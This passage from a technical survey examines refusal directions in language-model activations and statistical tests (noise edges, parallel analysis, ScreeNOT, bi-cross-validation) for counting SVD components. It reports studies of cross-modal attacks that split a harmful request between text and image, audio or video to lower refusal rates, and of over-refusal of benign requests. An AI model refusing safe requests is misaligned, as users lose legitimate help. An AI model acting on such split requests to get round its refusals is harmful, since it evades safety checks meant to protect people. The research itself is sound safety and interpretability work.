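| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.5 → 0.9 | 4.2 → 1.5 |
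| Gemma-4-E2B | 12.7 → 2.2 | 6.8 → 2.8 |

This is good evidence that the training generalises to new traits from familiar families, since each held-out trait belongs to a family used in training. It is weaker evidence about rank, because changes to the weights can affect activations outside the four-dimensional subspace, so the new traits' shifts need not lie within it. A researcher could check this by projecting each held-out shift onto the four components and measuring what fraction of its squared length the projection retains.

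A control experiment on Llama shows that part of the improvement comes from the training procedure itself. Cao replaced the trait components with a random four-dimensional subspace, which would contain almost none of the shifts. The average change for the 12 training traits still fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points, nearly half the reduction achieved with the trait components. The components still matter, because they produced a larger reduction and raised refusals of benign requests only from 14% to 15.5%, compared with 22% for the random subspace.

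### One request in several media

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, changed the medium of a request instead of its system prompt. They converted 520 harmful and 500 benign requests into 11 forms. The image and video versions show the request as black text on a white background, and the audio version is synthetic speech, so the wording stays the same. For combined media, they split the request, so the text might ask how to make "the thing in the image" while the image supplies the missing word.

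Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused over 90% of the harmful requests when each came in a single medium. Its refusal rate was 79% for text with an image, 84% for text with audio and 74% for text with video.

To find out what had changed inside this model, the team computed a separate refusal direction, rⱼ, for each medium j. These directions differ from Cao's rows because any shift that harmful and benign requests share cancels within rⱼ, even though a change of medium may move every activation a long way. Each rⱼ therefore captures only the contrast between harmful and benign requests in that medium, which can differ in direction or length from the same contrast in text.

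| Form of the request | Cosine with text refusal direction | Length relative to text |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Audio | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Video | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Text combined with one other medium | 0.73–0.86 | 0.45–0.72 |

The contrast hardly changes between single media, but it becomes much shorter when the request is split. Its strength along the text direction is its relative length multiplied by its cosine with that direction, so a vector half as long with a cosine of 0.8 would have a strength of 0.4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which separates the weakening due to length from the weakening due to direction. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute 88.3% of the variance to length and 9.8% to direction.

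These percentages probably overstate how much of the weakening is due to length, because variance squares each contribution. In the example, length accounts for 76% of the weakening on a logarithmic scale and direction for 24%. If the two varied across media in the same proportion, their shares of the variance would be 91% and 9%, ignoring covariance. It is also unclear how the team calculated the figures. The main text describes a log-linear decomposition, but the formula in the appendix adds the variance of lengths to the variance of cosines. Lengths depend on the scale of the activations and cosines do not, so under that formula, multiplying all the activations by a constant would change the split. The table still supports the general finding that length changed more than direction.

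The loss of length may come from splitting the request rather than from combining media. The combined versions are the only ones in the table that split the request, and the text half looks innocent by itself. A model that failed to put the halves together would treat harmful and benign requests more alike, which would shorten the contrast. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that splitting could confuse the model, although they consider it a realistic form of attack. They suggest comparing these versions with inputs that repeat the whole request in each medium, which would separate the two explanations.

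### Why a common direction can dominate a centred matrix

The team then applied PCA to seven refusal directions, one for each of the four single media and one for each of the three combinations of text with another medium. The first component explained about 80% of the variance. Seven directions have at most six components after centring, so an even split would give each component about 17%.

Centring makes this result less direct evidence for one common refusal direction than it appears to be. The paper doesn't state that the matrix was centred, but the scores on the first component imply it, since they are positive for single media and negative for combinations. Without centring, they would all have the same sign, because all seven vectors are within about 44 degrees of the text direction and therefore less than 90 degrees from each other.

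Suppose each refusal direction is

rⱼ = aⱼs + eⱼ

where s is a shared direction of length one, aⱼ is the strength of refusal in medium j, and eⱼ is specific to that medium. Centring replaces aⱼ with aⱼ minus the average strength. If the strengths are equal, the shared direction vanishes from the matrix entirely. If they vary, the shared direction remains in proportion to how much they vary.

Suppose, for example, that the medium-specific parts have length 1.5 and are perpendicular to s and to one another. The table shows the first component's share of the total squared size for two sets of strengths.

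| Strengths of the seven vectors | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 | 97% | 80% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 98% | 17% |

The uncentred figures show that the vectors share a direction equally well in both rows. The centred figure falls from 80% to 17% only because the strengths no longer vary. Uncentred SVD therefore shows whether the media have a common refusal direction, while centred SVD shows how their refusal directions differ.

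The results fit this account. Wang, Li and colleagues call the first component an "intensity axis" because it separates long vectors from short ones. When they analysed only the four single media, whose vectors have similar lengths, that axis no longer came first. The leading component resembled the second component from the earlier analysis, which separates text and audio from image and video. The 80% figure therefore depends on including the weaker combined forms alongside the single ones.

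Real combined media also change the direction (the measured cosines are 0.73 to 0.86), so the first component may include some of that change as well as length. The team concludes that the refusal directions lie in a two-dimensional subspace, with one axis for refusal and one for the type of medium. That is right if the first centred component is parallel to the average refusal direction; otherwise, the average adds a third dimension. Reporting the cosine between that component and the average direction would settle the question.

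The team extracted a shared direction with uncentred SVD, which suits that purpose. They compared it with the text direction and the simple average by adding each vector to the model's activations. At the weakest of the three strengths they tried, the model refused 91 to 92% of harmful combined-media requests and answered 93 to 94% of benign ones, whichever vector they used. This similarity is unsurprising, since the first uncentred component is usually close to the average when all the vectors point roughly the same way. At the highest strength, the model refused nearly all harmful requests with each of the three vectors, but it answered more benign requests with the SVD vector (46%) than with the average (41%) or the text direction (39%).

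### Emotional wording along one fitted direction

A researcher can also choose a direction in advance and measure how far a variant shifts activations along it. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for emotional wording in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, placing a sentence before each of 256 benign and 256 harmful requests. The regular version uses sentences such as "I remain composed as I put this into words", and the emotional version uses sentences such as "I feel overwhelmed by anxiety as I put this into words". The added sentences are similar in structure, so the comparison largely controls for added length, which a comparison with no system prompt cannot do.

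To obtain the direction, the team trained a probe on regular requests to distinguish those the model refused from those it answered. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the measured shift for request i is

w·(hᵢ emotional − hᵢ regular)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the regular requests' projections onto w. Positive values mean movement towards refusal. Fitting w only to regular requests is a sensible precaution, because the direction cannot then adapt to the emotional shifts it is meant to measure.

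On requests kept for validation, emotional wording moved benign requests towards refusal in both models, while harmful requests showed no consistent shift. The refusal rate for benign requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen. This is another interaction between request and variant, and averaging over all requests would have diluted the effect.

The method gives one number per request, so it cannot show whether emotional wording changes activations along one direction or fifty. Miao and colleagues also construct a 32-dimensional "refusal subspace", but they chose the number 32 themselves. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few learned features, and selected the 32 features whose directions were most closely aligned with w. These features accounted for only 30% of the average emotional shift along w in Llama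 and 59% in Qwen.

SVD of the individual shifts, with benign and harmful requests in separate matrices, would show how many directions emotional wording affects. The probe could then help identify which of those directions relate to refusal.

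## How many singular values stand above noise?

The SVD of a difference matrix with 200 rows returns 200 components even if the entries are random numbers, so a researcher needs a rule for deciding which components reflect real structure.

### Why a share of the variance is not a test

Keeping enough components to reach 80% or 95% of the variance gives a count for any matrix, including one of pure noise. For a matrix with 200 rows and 4,096 columns of independent random numbers of equal variance, the count is about 146 at 80% and about 185 at 95%.

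The same rule can miss real components. If the noise has standard deviation σ, its largest singular value is about 78σ. If there are also two real components, with singular values of 2,000σ and 200σ, the first accounts for 82% of the total. The 80% rule therefore counts only one component, even though the second is far larger than the largest noise singular value.

Comparing a count with the count for noise doesn't solve the problem either. Nakamura's centred count of about 78, also from 200 rows, is far below 185. But noise that varied equally along 100 directions, and not at all along the others, would give about the same count, so the count alone doesn't show that any of those components is more than noise.

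An older method is the scree plot, which Cattell proposed in 1966. The researcher plots the singular values from largest to smallest and looks for an "elbow", where a steep drop gives way to a gentle slope. *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) describes this as a vague heuristic, often applied by eye. It has some basis, because the elbow lies at the upper edge of the noise when the data contain a few strong components and simple noise (Gavish and Donoho, 2013, *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/√3*). But the plot gives no error rate, and singular values that decline smoothly have no clear elbow.

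### Counting to 80% in a study of over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a safe request that resembles a harmful one, such as a request to classify the sentiment of a violent sentence. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared it with refusal of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by counting the principal components needed to reach 80% of the variance at each layer. Over-refusal consistently required more components, and Maskey and colleagues concluded that it occupies a higher-dimensional subspace.

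This count uses the activations on refused requests, not the differences between refused and answered requests. PCA centres these activations, so the count leaves out any shift that all refused requests share and includes their differences in topic, task and wording.

The task strongly affects these activations. Maskey and colleagues measured clustering with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter, better separated groups. Grouping activations by task scored up to 0.45, while grouping them by refused and answered requests within a task scored at most 0.17.

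Even so, the number of tasks does not explain the higher count for over-refusal. The over-refusals came from two tasks (20 from sentiment analysis and 28 from translation), while the harmful refusals came from all five. The averages of two tasks differ along one direction, so most of the over-refusal count must come from variation within tasks, probably including the variety of the enclosed texts. The harmful count could also be low for a reason unrelated to refusal. If one group of harmful requests lay far from the others, much of the variance would fall into a single component.

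Sample size does not explain the difference either, because smaller samples tend to lower the count. The study reports 48 over-refusals and 75 harmful refusals, although its per-task figures for harmful refusals add up to 104. It would be useful to repeat the count on 48 of the study's 64 answered requests from the same two tasks. If these needed as many components as the over-refusals, the over-refusal count would mainly reflect how varied the texts are.

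A second analysis is closer to the question because it does use differences. For each task, the team computed a separate direction for each type of refusal, then measured how much of each task's set a single direction could capture.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

The gap is large only in Llama, so Maskey and colleagues describe the over-refusal result as weaker in the other two models. Noise may account for some of the gap. In the larger data set behind this analysis, several tasks produced fewer than 20 over-refusals in Llama. If each coordinate of an activation varies with standard deviation σ, an average over 12 requests contains noise of length about 64σ/√12, or 18σ. Noise vectors from different tasks are nearly perpendicular, which makes the directions look more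 varied than they are. The harmful directions contain noise too, but the over-refusal directions were noticeably shorter, so noise may make up a larger share of them.

### What pure noise looks like

"Noise" here means variation between requests that follows no common pattern. Activations have no measurement error in the usual sense, because a model computes the same activation, apart from rounding, every time it processes the same input. The simplest statistical model of the noise is white noise, in which the entries of the matrix are independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

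In a white-noise matrix with n = 200 rows and d = 4,096 columns, each row has a length of about σ√4,096 = 64σ. If the rows were exactly perpendicular and equally long, all 200 singular values would be 64σ. Random rows are only nearly perpendicular, which spreads the singular values above and below 64σ.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this spread for large matrices. With β = n/d and each singular value s rescaled to x = s/(σ√d), the density in the form given by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, is

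f(x) = √(4β − (x² − 1 − β)²) / (πβx), for x between 1 − √β and 1 + √β

In the original units, the noise lies between

σ(√d − √n) and σ(√d + √n)

For the 200 by 4,096 matrix, the noise singular values range from 64σ − 14σ = 50σ to 64σ + 14σ = 78σ, and the upper limit is the noise edge. In a finite matrix, the largest noise value varies slightly around this edge. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2019) gives a formula for the scale of that variation, which is about 0.2σ here.

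Centring hardly moves the edge, so the same figures apply to centred and uncentred noise.

### The weakest component that SVD can detect

When a real component is added to noise, its singular value changes. Let θ be the component's singular value without the noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that, in large matrices, it emerges from the noise only if

θ > σ(nd)^(1/4)

For the example, the limit is about 30σ. Above it, the measured singular value is

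y = √((θ² + dσ²)(θ² + nσ²)) / θ

and the squared cosine between the measured and true directions in activation space is

1 − dσ²(θ² + nσ²) / (θ²(θ² + dσ²))

| True singular value | Measured singular value | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30σ or less | 78σ (the noise edge) | 0 |
| 40σ | 80σ | 0.44 |
| 60σ | 90σ | 0.66 |
| 100σ | 120σ | 0.84 |
| 200σ | 211σ | 0.95 |

The measured singular value is always too large, especially for weak components. A true singular value of 40σ appears as 80σ, and its measured direction is mostly noise. A researcher can therefore have good evidence that a component exists but a poor estimate of its direction, which matters if they plan to ablate that direction or use it in a probe.

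A component below the limit can still be useful. A singular value of 30σ over 200 requests corresponds to a typical shift of 30σ/√200, or about 2.1σ, per request. If the researcher knew the direction in advance, the noise along it would be σ, and an average shift much smaller than 2.1σ would be measurable. SVD needs a larger shift because it must find the direction in 4,096 dimensions.

The smallest detectable shift per request is σ(d/n)^(1/4), so it falls slowly as the number of requests grows. Raising the number from 200 to 800 lowers it from 2.1σ to 1.5σ.

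### The Gavish–Donoho threshold

Gavish and Donoho asked which components to keep in order to reconstruct the noise-free matrix with the smallest squared error. For noise of known size, their threshold is

σ√d · √(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)))

With 200 rows and 4,096 columns, the second factor is 1.505 and the threshold is about 96σ. For a square matrix, the second factor is the 4/√3 in the title of Gavish and Donoho's paper.

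The threshold is higher than the noise edge because keeping a badly estimated component can do more harm than dropping it. Dropping a component costs an error of θ². Keeping it costs

y² + θ² − 2yθ·cos(a)·cos(b)

where a and b are the angles between the estimated and true singular vectors on the two sides of the matrix. Keeping the component is therefore better only if y is less than 2θ·cos(a)·cos(b). In the example, the two costs are equal when the true singular value is about 69σ and the measured one 96σ.

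A measured value of 90σ thus comes from a real component, but including that component makes the reconstruction worse. The noise edge is the more relevant cutoff for counting dimensions. The Gavish–Donoho threshold is suited to using the estimated components, for example to remove noise from the differences.

In practice σ is unknown, so Gavish and Donoho estimate it from the median singular value, which a few strong components barely affect. For this matrix shape, the threshold is about 1.52 times the median, and by the same reasoning the noise edge is about 1.23 times the median. Both figures assume white noise.

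### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the formula for the noise edge with a simulation. Dobriban and Owen set out a common version, which builds the noise matrices from the data:

1. Centre the matrix.
2. Shuffle the entries within each column separately. Each coordinate keeps its own set of values, but the patterns that link coordinates disappear.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, typically 19 times in all.
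4. Accept the first component if its singular value is larger than the first singular value of every shuffled matrix. Then compare the second with the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

If the data were pure noise, the real matrix would be one of 20 equivalent matrices, so its first singular value would be the largest about 5% of the time. This is therefore the chance of accepting any component from pure noise.

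A stricter variant compares every component with the largest singular value of each shuffled matrix. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, recommend this variant when it is important not to count too many components. It never accepts more components than the original rule, but it is more likely to miss weak ones.

Hong and colleagues also replace shuffling with random changes of sign. Each entry of the matrix keeps its size, and its sign flips with probability one half. If the noise is independent from entry to entry and symmetric around zero, they prove that the chance of accepting any component from pure noise is at most

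1 − ⌊qT⌋/(T + 1)

where T is the number of simulated matrices, q is the quantile that a component must exceed, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Using the maximum of 19 matrices gives 5%. The 95th percentile of 100 matrices gives a slightly higher bound of 5.9%.

### Calculating the edge without simulation

Dobriban and Owen's deterministic version calculates the noise edge from the variances of the columns, using a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law that allows those variances to differ. It gives the same answer every time and ran 10 to 15 times faster than the simulated version in their tests. To avoid borderline components, they suggest keeping a component only if its singular value is at least 1.05 times the calculated edge.

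Both versions can miss real components when another component is very large, a problem known as shadowing. Shuffling turns the large component's variance into noise, which raises the threshold for all the others. If one component held 80% of a matrix's total squared size, spread evenly over the coordinates, the estimated noise variance would be five times too high. The estimated edge would then rise from 78σ to about 175σ, and the test would miss any component measured between those values. Nakamura's uncentred matrices had a leading component about this large in the middle layers, but it was nearly the average row, so centring would remove most of the effect.

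Dobriban and Owen's remedy is to subtract each accepted component and recalculate the edge before testing the next one. This can fail badly, as they found with genetic data from 1,043 people at 9,730 positions in the genome.

| Method | Components accepted |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis with shuffling | 212 |
| Deterministic version | 122 |
| Deterministic version, subtracting each accepted component | 1,042 |
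| The same, keeping only components it can estimate well | 4 |

In the third method, each subtraction lowered the edge enough to admit the next component, until every component had been admitted. The fourth method decides whether to keep a component by the same comparison as Gavish and Donoho. Dobriban and Owen prefer its answer but call it conservative, because components 5 to 8 also showed visible structure. They had data from five times as many people as there were requests in Nakamura's audit, and the count still ranged from 4 to 1,042 depending on the method. A paper that reports only that it used "parallel analysis" therefore omits much of what determines its result.

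### Two simulations that cannot work

Differences between two forms of a request have an arbitrary sign, since a researcher could subtract A from B or B from A. It may therefore seem natural to simulate noise by flipping the signs of whole rows. But doing so leaves every singular value unchanged. Flipping rows multiplies M by a diagonal matrix S whose entries are 1 or −1, and

(SM)ᵀ(SM) = MᵀSᵀSM = MᵀM

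because SᵀS is the identity. The singular values of M are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM, so every simulated matrix ties exactly with the real one. A rule that requires the real value to be larger would always return zero components, however strong the signal. The flips must be independent for each entry.

Shuffling within columns fails for a different reason if the matrix is not centred. It preserves column averages, so each shuffled matrix has the same average row as the original. If a shared shift has a singular value of 500σ, every shuffled matrix will also have a leading singular value of about 500σ. Whether the first component passes would then depend on chance, and the procedure would usually stop there without testing the others. Centring first solves this problem, but it removes the shared shift, which then needs its own test.

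Randomly flipping the signs of whole rows can test for a shared shift, though it is useless for testing singular values. The researcher measures the length of the average row, flips rows at random many times, and counts how often the new average is at least as long as the original. If the rows are independent and there is no shared shift, each row is as likely to point one way as the other. Flipping a whole row preserves any correlation between its coordinates, so the test does not require white noise.

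The test for a shared shift is also more sensitive than SVD because it doesn't have to estimate the shift's weights, which are the same in every row. In white noise with 200 rows, it would nearly always detect a shift with a singular value of 20σ, which is below the 30σ limit for an unknown component.

This method does not suit every difference matrix. Labunets subtracted the same harmless average from each harmful activation, so any error in that average appears in every row and could look like a shared shift. Here, a researcher could instead shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the requests and recompute the difference between the averages.

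If the shared shift and k centred components all pass their tests, the differences have k + 1 dimensions above noise, or k if the shift lies in the space spanned by the components.

### How activations break the assumptions

White noise is a poor model of activations. Some requests may vary more than others, and the coordinates of an activation are correlated because the model encodes many properties across large numbers of coordinates. Some matrices also contain several rows from the same request. The table shows how these departures from white noise affect a 200 by 4,096 matrix of pure noise. The average variance per entry is σ² in every case, so shuffling the columns would always put the edge at about 78σ.

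| Type of noise | Largest singular value | Noise components above 78σ |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 78σ | about 0 |
| Half the requests have three times the standard deviation of the rest | 99σ | more than 80 |
| All variation lies equally along 100 directions | 155σ | about 54 |
| 20 requests, each with the same departure in 10 variants | 216σ | 20 |

When some requests are noisier than others, shuffling each column can overcount components, because it mixes noisy and quiet entries and makes the simulated noise more uniform than the real noise. Hong and colleagues show this with a matrix that had one real component and noise that varied between regions. Shuffling gave a count of 11, while randomly flipping the signs of entries gave the correct count of 1, because each entry kept its position and size.

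Sign flips can also miss components, because they only break up those that extend over many requests and coordinates. If a component consists of one coordinate with very large values, flipping their signs doesn't change the length of that coordinate's column. The simulated matrices then have an equally large singular value, so the test doesn't detect the component. Researchers should check whether a few coordinates dominate their leading components before relying on sign flips.

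Correlations between coordinates are probably the most serious problem for activations, because neither shuffling nor entrywise sign flips preserve them. The simulated noise spreads over all 4,096 dimensions even if the real variation lies mostly in 100, so the estimated noise edge is too low. Any topic or style that varies at random between requests can then pass as a significant component. Such a component reflects real structure, but it is not evidence about refusal.

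Cao's study had 12 shifts, and so 12 rows, for each request. If part of the shift is specific to the request and the same under any system prompt, all 12 rows share it, and a test that treats the rows as independent will count it as structure. Hong and colleagues note that their method can be adapted to blocks of dependent entries. Here, a researcher could draw one random sign for each request-coordinate pair and apply it to all 12 rows, which would keep the shared part in the simulated noise.

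A researcher could also use real activations for the comparison, by splitting the harmless requests into two groups and subtracting their activations in the same way as for the harmful and harmless requests. The resulting matrix would have realistic variances and correlations but no difference in harmfulness, so its largest singular values would give a more credible threshold. The harmless requests would have to be as varied in topic and wording as the harmful ones, or the threshold would be too low. Bi-cross-validation avoids simulated noise by testing whether the components predict held-out entries.

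### ScreeNOT

Donoho and colleagues developed ScreeNOT to extend the Gavish–Donoho threshold to correlated noise. It estimates the noise from the measured singular values, so the researcher does not have to know how the noise is correlated. Its inputs are the singular values y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ …, the dimensions of the matrix, and a loose upper limit K on the number of real components.

The K largest singular values may contain signal, so ScreeNOT first replaces them with an extrapolation from the values below them. For i from 1 to K, the replacement is

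ỹᵢ = yₖ₊₁ + (yₖ₊₁ − y₂ₖ₊₁)·(1 − ((i − 1)/K)^(2/3)) / (2^(2/3) − 1)

where the subscript k stands for K. The other values stay as they are. From this estimate of the noise, ScreeNOT calculates two functions,

φ(y) = average of y/(y² − ỹᵢ²) over all i

φ̃(y) = βφ(y) + (1 − β)/y

and multiplies them to obtain D(y) = φ(y)φ̃(y). The threshold is the value of y above the estimated noise at which

y·D′(y)/D(y) = −4

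This equation expresses the same balance between keeping and dropping a component as before, with the estimated noise in place of white noise.

In one demonstration, Donoho and colleagues added four components, with singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, to a 500 by 500 matrix of correlated noise and set K to 12. ScreeNOT kept three components. An exhaustive search confirmed that keeping three gave the smallest possible error, although the true rank was four.

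ScreeNOT can therefore give the best threshold for reconstruction and still undercount. Donoho and colleagues say that parallel analysis may be preferable for counting significant factors. ScreeNOT also works best when there are few real components and K is small compared with the number of rows, which may not be true of activations that vary with many topics. If the differences had 50 real components and the researcher set K to 12, most of the 50 would enter the noise estimate and raise the threshold. Repeating the calculation with several values of K would show how much the result depends on K.

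### Components and curved structure

A correct count of components can still be larger than the number of independent ways the data vary. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, examined nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, and the first two components explained about 94% of the variance. Four rules, including the Gavish–Donoho threshold, gave a count of 2. Marchetti argues that the teeth lie near a closed curve, so one number, the position along the curve, would describe most of the variation.

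The evidence for a curve was clear with cosine distance between teeth but not with ordinary distance. The geometric point does not depend on that example. Points on a circle vary in only one way, but SVD needs two components to describe them, and no noise test would reduce the count to one. If refusal strength moved activations along a bent path, SVD would likewise find more than one component, and each could be well above noise.

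## How is held-out error compared across ranks?

A rank-k approximation of a difference matrix has a squared error equal to the sum of the squared singular values it leaves out. For singular values of 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the errors at ranks 0 to 5 are 122, 22, 6, 2, 1 and 0. Adding a component can only lower this error, so a researcher who minimised it would keep every component, including those that describe noise.

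The usual solution is to fit a model to part of the data and measure its error on the rest, but the most obvious way of doing this fails with SVD.

### Why holding out rows is not enough

Suppose a researcher computes components v₁, v₂, … from some of the requests and tests them on the others. The natural approximation of a test row x is its projection onto the first k components:

x̂ = (x·v₁)v₁ + … + (x·vₖ)vₖ

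Because the components are orthogonal and have length one, the squared error is

|x − x̂|² = |x|² − (x·v₁)² − … − (x·vₖ)²

The first k + 1 components include the first k, so raising the rank by one subtracts another square, (x·vₖ₊₁)², from the test error. This square is never negative. As Perry (2009) points out in *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning*, the test error therefore never rises, whatever the true structure of the data.

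The weights x·vⱼ are computed from the test row x, so the row is used in its own reconstruction and is not fully held out. Even a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space removes on average 1/4,096 of a row's squared length.

Held-out rows are still useful for judging a subspace whose rank is already fixed, because they played no part in choosing its directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses them this way to test a "language subspace". For each maths problem and pair of languages, it subtracts one language's activations from the other's and calculates the share of the difference's squared length that lies in the subspace. It then averages these shares over problems and 55 language pairs.

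This average can differ a lot from the share of the pooled total. If a subspace captures 90 of the 100 units of one difference and 0.1 of the 1 unit of another, the average share is 50% but the pooled share is 89%. Neither share falls as rank increases, so neither has a peak that would identify the right number of components.

### Holding out a block

Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-Cross-Validation of the SVD and the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, solve the problem by holding out rows and columns together. For a difference matrix, this means holding out some requests and some coordinates of the activations. After reordering, the matrix has four blocks:

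| | Held-out columns | Other columns |
|---|---|---|
| **Held-out rows** | A | B |
| **Other rows** | C | D |

The method predicts A from the other three blocks:

Â = B·(Dₖ)⁺·C

Here Dₖ is the best rank-k approximation to D, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero singular values and keeps the zeros at zero. If Dₖ is the sum of σⱼuⱼvⱼᵀ over its k components, then (Dₖ)⁺ is the sum of (1/σⱼ)vⱼuⱼᵀ over the same components.

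If the matrix has rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) and the 2 is held out, then B = 4, C = 3 and D = 6. The rank-1 prediction is 4 × (1/6) × 3 = 2, which is correct. This works because the first row is two-thirds of the second, so B/D gives that ratio (4/6), and multiplying it by C gives the missing entry.

The same reasoning works for larger matrices without noise. If the whole matrix and D both have rank k, the rows of C and D together span all the rows of the matrix. There is therefore a matrix of weights W with B = WD and A = WC. The columns of C also lie in the space spanned by the columns of D, so DD⁺C = C. It follows that

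BD⁺C = WDD⁺C = WC = A

Owen and Perry also describe the method as a form of principal components regression. A researcher finds the components of D, uses the training rows to learn how their weights predict the held-out columns, and applies that rule to the held-out rows. The prediction never uses A, so an extra component can make it worse. If the matrix is pure noise, Â is independent of A, and the expected squared error is the expected squared size of A plus that of Â, so any nonzero prediction has a higher expected error than predicting zero.

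To use all the data, the researcher divides the rows into h groups and the columns into l groups, holds out each of the h × l blocks in turn, and adds up the squared errors at each rank. The researcher then chooses the rank with the smallest total.

### A small example with noise

In this matrix, every entry is 5 plus some noise, so the underlying signal has rank 1:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
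| 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Dividing the rows and columns in half gives four blocks. When the top-left block, A, is held out, D is the bottom-right block, with singular values 9 and 1. The rank-1 prediction is 4.5 for all four entries of A, with a squared error of 0.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 5. At rank 2, the prediction happens to equal B, and the error is 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20. The second component of D is noise, and the pseudo-inverse divides by that component's small singular value, so the noise has a large effect on the prediction.

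The table gives the totals for three kinds of error. For held-out rows, the top and bottom halves are each held out in turn, and for held-out blocks, each of the four blocks is.

| Rank | Error on the fitted matrix | Error on held-out rows | Error on held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 376 | 376 | 376 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 13.2 | 64.5 |

Only the last column has a minimum at rank 1.

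Holding out rows and columns separately can make the chosen rank too high. An older method by Eastment and Krzanowski predicts each entry by combining two SVDs, one computed without the entry's row and the other without its column. Its prediction error usually falls as the rank rises. In Owen and Perry's simulation with ten real components, the method consistently chose a rank near 20, the largest they tried.

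### How much to hold out

Larger held-out blocks make it easier to reject noise, but they leave less data for finding weak components. Owen and Perry tested three block sizes on simulated 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. Some matrices had 50 equally strong components, and in others each component was half the size of the one before. The table gives the average rank chosen in ten simulations.

| Signal | Best rank | 200 × 200 blocks | 500 × 500 blocks | 800 × 800 blocks |
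|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 equal components, strong | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.9 |
| 50 equal components, medium | 0 | 42.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Halving components, strong | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Halving components, medium | 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 |

The 500 × 500 blocks gave the smallest possible error in all 60 simulated matrices. Owen and Perry recommend dividing the rows into two or three groups, and the columns likewise, although holding out half the rows and half the columns worked less well on a much smaller matrix.

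"Best rank" in the table means the rank that reconstructs the signal most accurately. In the second row it is 0, even though the signal has 50 components, each about 1.4 times the smallest size that SVD can detect. Like the Gavish–Donoho threshold, bi-cross-validation estimates this best rank, which can be lower than the number of components in the signal.

For a matrix of 200 requests and 4,096 coordinates, holding out half of the requests and half of the coordinates also makes weak components harder to detect. If a component is spread evenly, its singular value in the training block is about half of its value in the full matrix, but the smallest detectable value falls only by a factor of √2. The component therefore needs a singular value of about 43σ in the full matrix to be detected, instead of 30σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

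Adding a noise component also raises the held-out error very little. By Owen and Perry's approximation, the rise is about 0.03% when one component is fitted to pure noise of this shape. Such a small rise can still be reliable because the noise in the held-out entries is the same at every rank and largely cancels when a researcher compares two ranks on the same blocks. But Owen and Perry warn that both kinds of mistake become more likely when a matrix is much longer in one dimension than the other.

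Like the noise tests, bi-cross-validation counts components that come from the topics of the requests, because these components make the coordinates in B useful for predicting those in A.

The method can also miss a component confined to a few rows or columns. A matrix with only one nonzero entry has rank 1, but that entry's value cannot be predicted from the others. Owen and Perry suggest multiplying the matrix by random rotations on both sides, which spreads such components across the matrix. For activations, rotating only the coordinates is safer, because rotating the rows would mix training requests with test requests.

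Unequal noise across coordinates is another difficulty. *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis* (2015) adapts the method to this case by estimating the noise variances along with the low-rank part of the training block.

### Holding out single entries

Wold proposed a different approach in 1978, which is to hold out entries scattered over the whole matrix. Ordinary SVD cannot handle missing entries, so Perry uses an iterative algorithm:

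1. Fill each missing entry with the average of the known entries in its column.
2. Compute the SVD and keep the first k components.
3. Replace the missing entries with their values in this approximation, leaving the known entries alone.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error on the known entries stops changing.

The researcher does this for each rank k and measures the error on the held-out entries. Those entries do not affect their own predictions, so the error can rise with k.

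The result is less well defined than an ordinary SVD. If a 2 by 2 matrix has 1s on the diagonal and the other two entries are missing, filling them with 1s gives the lowest rank, while filling them with 0s gives the smallest total size. The algorithm can also stop at a suboptimal solution, and the solution for k components may not be contained in the solution for k + 1.

Even so, it did well in Perry's simulations, which used 100 by 50 matrices with six real components. The table shows how many times out of 100 matrices each method chose the rank with the lowest true prediction error.

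| Components and noise | Held-out blocks | Held-out entries |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, white noise | 99 | 100 |
| Strong, noise variance differs by row and column | 32 | 97 |
| Strong, heavy-tailed noise | 61 | 99 |
| Weak, white noise | 56 | 65 |
| Weak, noise variance differs by row and column | 9 | 34 |

Perry cautions that the table may exaggerate the advantage for strong components, because choosing slightly too many reduces accuracy only a little. Beyond the best rank, the true error and the error for held-out blocks stayed nearly flat, while the error for held-out entries rose steeply. In the last row of the table, block hold-out usually chose too many components and entrywise hold-out usually chose too few.

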